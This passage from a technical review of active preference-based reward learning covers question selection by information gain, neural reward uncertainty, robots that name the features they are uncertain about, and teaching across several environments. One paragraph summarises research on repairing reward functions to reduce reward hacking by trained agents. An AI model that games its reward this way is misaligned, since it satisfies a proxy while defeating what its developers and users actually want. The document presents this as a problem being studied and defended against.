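The (1, −1) question is ideal for a judge who never errs, but nearly useless for a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry formula, because no plausible reward separates the two answers by more than one point. Multiplying both differences by five tests the same trade-off but makes the choice much clearer.

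A reply to a two-way comparison gives at most one bit of information, so narrowing a range to a thousandth of its width takes at least ten perfect replies. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) adds that the information gained per question tends to fall as learning goes on. Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for asking from each question's gain, and prove that the developer should stop when every remaining question's penalty exceeds its gain.

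They also tested the method on people, 15 in two simulations and 12 with a real robot. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulations they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions.

### Questions that matter in use

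Information gain treats all uncertainty about the weights as equally important. If the developer cares only about the (3, −2) pair and the judge never errs, asking about that pair settles it. The (1, −1) question has higher information gain but settles the pair only half the time. In the other half of cases, 60 per cent of the remaining rewards favour the longer answer and 40 per cent favour the shorter one.

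*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the developer define what counts as agreement between two rewards, such as predicting the same choices or having a small EPIC distance. The method picks the question whose answer is expected to make two rewards drawn from the posterior agree most. The developer can measure agreement on the inputs where the reward will be used, even if people answer questions about different inputs.

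In one test, the method learned a reward for writing quality from comments on a Reddit forum about pets and applied it to a forum about philosophy. In another, it moved a feeding task from one robot arm to a different model of arm. The method beat ordinary information gain in both tests. However, simulated judges supplied all the replies, and the rewards had at most a few dozen parameters.

Neural reward models have too many parameters for the usual calculation of uncertainty. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) track uncertainty along only 200 directions in a network's parameters and update it after each reply. They can then draw 100 plausible reward models with little computation, whereas an ensemble requires training each member.

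They compared this with four other methods on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions each. Their method predicted held-out preferences at least as well as the others and ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five. They also tried choosing the question on which the sampled models disagreed most, but only choosing by information gain did at least as well as choosing at random for all five methods. This suggests that disagreement alone is a poor way to choose questions. Policies trained on the rewards from all five methods performed about equally well, so better predictions did not produce better agents.

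Choosing questions carefully may help even less with language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit over random sampling when training models of up to 7 billion parameters directly on preferences. The paper attributes this to the models' strong tendencies from pretraining and the rich pool of answers they produce for comparison. But the experiments covered only one selection strategy and measured the trained policy, so they don't show whether better questions would rule out more rewards.

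### Robots that say what confuses them

A person who teaches a robot by demonstration may overlook something that matters to them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for such oversights by checking how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If someone always keeps a cup upright but carries it past a laptop at varying distances, they either don't care about the laptop or weren't paying attention to it. The robot can't tell which, so it says, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. A language model first removes features that are probably irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple.

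Twelve people tested this by guiding a real robot arm by hand. On a scale where 1 is the full range of true reward, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot just asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed what it had learned.

Much of this gain depended on how the algorithm used the demonstrations. After the robot named a feature, the algorithm treated the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about that feature. Without this weighting, the reward got worse by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. Naming the feature still changed what people attended to. Most said they had emphasised it, whereas those who watched the robot's attempt often misjudged what the robot had failed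 to learn. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce people's workload.

A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its beliefs about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Selecting comparisons by information gain then favours those that vary the poorly taught features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about them.

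In simulation, this improved the true reward by an average of 13.0 per cent over standard information gain after five questions. The largest improvement was 30.8 per cent, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the adjusted starting beliefs and a sentence naming the uncertain feature each improved the learned reward, and using both helped more. The researchers gave the robot a correct list of the poorly taught features, so the study doesn't show what happens when the robot's diagnosis is wrong.

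Directing people's attention to one feature can also hide how they weigh it against others. Suppose a developer tells the judge in the two-weight example to look only at sources. The judge will prefer the answer with more sources, which shows that b is positive but not how many words a source is worth. In simulations by Merker and colleagues, naming a poorly taught feature helped at first, but performance later declined because the replies carried no information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant in their study was unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

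### Several kinds of feedback, several environments

People can give other kinds of feedback too. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, consider demonstrations, comparisons, corrections to a robot's behaviour and emergency stops. If people make no mistakes, each of these gives one or more inequalities of the form

w · (features of the better behaviour − features of the worse behaviour) ≥ 0,

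where w is the list of reward weights. The volume of the region that satisfies all the inequalities measures how much ambiguity remains.

With only five pieces of feedback in a small grid, demonstrations left the smallest region of possible rewards, because one demonstration implies that every action in it was at least as good as the alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest, because they can rank any two behaviours, including two bad ones, whereas demonstrations show only what is best.

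Even unlimited feedback of every kind can leave the reward ambiguous if it all comes from one environment. Suppose a website requires exactly one source for every 100 words. Length and sourcing then always rise together, so people's choices show only that a + b is positive. On a second site without this rule, a developer could ask the (1, −1) question. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that if a second environment allows differences between behaviours that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce, some wrong reward fits all the feedback from the first environment but not all the feedback from both.

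Their algorithm first picks a few environments that together allow as many different inequalities as possible, then picks feedback within them. They tested it on 50 grids and 50 mazes containing lava, holding back ten of each. The learned rewards caused no regret in the held-back grids and almost none in the held-back mazes. For every type of feedback, the same amount chosen at random did worse. Contact with lava mattered most in the mazes, but random comparisons seldom involved a difference in it, so emergency stops were more useful.

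Mixing demonstrations with another kind of feedback brought regret close to zero, but so did well-chosen feedback of a single kind. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for varying the environments than for mixing kinds of feedback. It also assumes a teacher who knows the true reward and never makes a mistake. A developer who is still trying to learn the reward can't choose feedback this well.

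### Where reading the model helps

Someone who notices that a reward tree ignores a feature can check whether the feature varied in the comparisons. If it varied widely and independently of the others, the judges probably didn't care about it. If it hardly varied, the tree doesn't show whether they cared, but new comparisons could. For example, a developer who saw that the CartPole tree ignored the ends of the track could ask people to compare two clips with the pole upright, one with the cart in bounds and one with it out of bounds.

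An automatic method might never select that question. Its pool of clips may contain none like these, and it selects clips on which the rewards disagree, but the rewards may all ignore the track's ends.

Reading a reward model also helps in designing the question. Researchers can change one feature at a time to learn whether people care about it, or set two features against each other to learn how people trade them off. The RoboCar tree rewarded staying in a corridor that most successful cars had used, so a useful comparison would show one car reaching a goal outside the corridor and another staying inside it without reaching a goal.

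A developer who can't spot the fault by reading the reward function can look for it in an agent's behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train an agent on a human-written reward and ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. They then learn a correction to add to the reward. The method is designed to keep the reward unchanged where it already matched people's choices, and elsewhere to favour lowering the reward for behaviour they rejected. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, it matched or beat every alternative and needed substantially fewer comparisons.

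Such comparisons can be highly informative. If a reward for length alone and a reward for sourcing alone are equally plausible, asking a judge to compare the unsourced 1,000-word answer that the length reward favours with the ordinary 400-word one gains 0.92 bits of information. Asking about a pair in which one answer leads by one unit on both measures gains nothing, because the two rewards make the same prediction.

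### What further questions can't settle

Inconsistent replies make every question less informative. If judges on Anthropic-HH err about 24.5 per cent of the time, as their rate of agreement could imply, one reply gives at most 0.2 bits of information. A developer would then need at least five times as many replies as they would from perfect judges. Judges may also want different things. When Zhou and Biyik used replies from many people, none of the five methods predicted them well. Their own method assumes that the plausible rewards cluster around a single best one, so they recommend it mainly for learning one person's preferences.

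Questions also can't distinguish between rewards outside the chosen class of models. Suppose the judges stop caring about length beyond 500 words, but the developer considers only weighted sums. Every plausible weighted sum scores a 1,000-word answer higher than a 500-word answer with the same number of sources. If the judges make no errors, the expected information gain from this comparison is zero, so the method would never choose it. If the developer asked anyway, the judges would call it a tie, which no plausible weighted sum predicts. To guard against this, the developer can reserve some questions for pairs on which all the plausible rewards agree.
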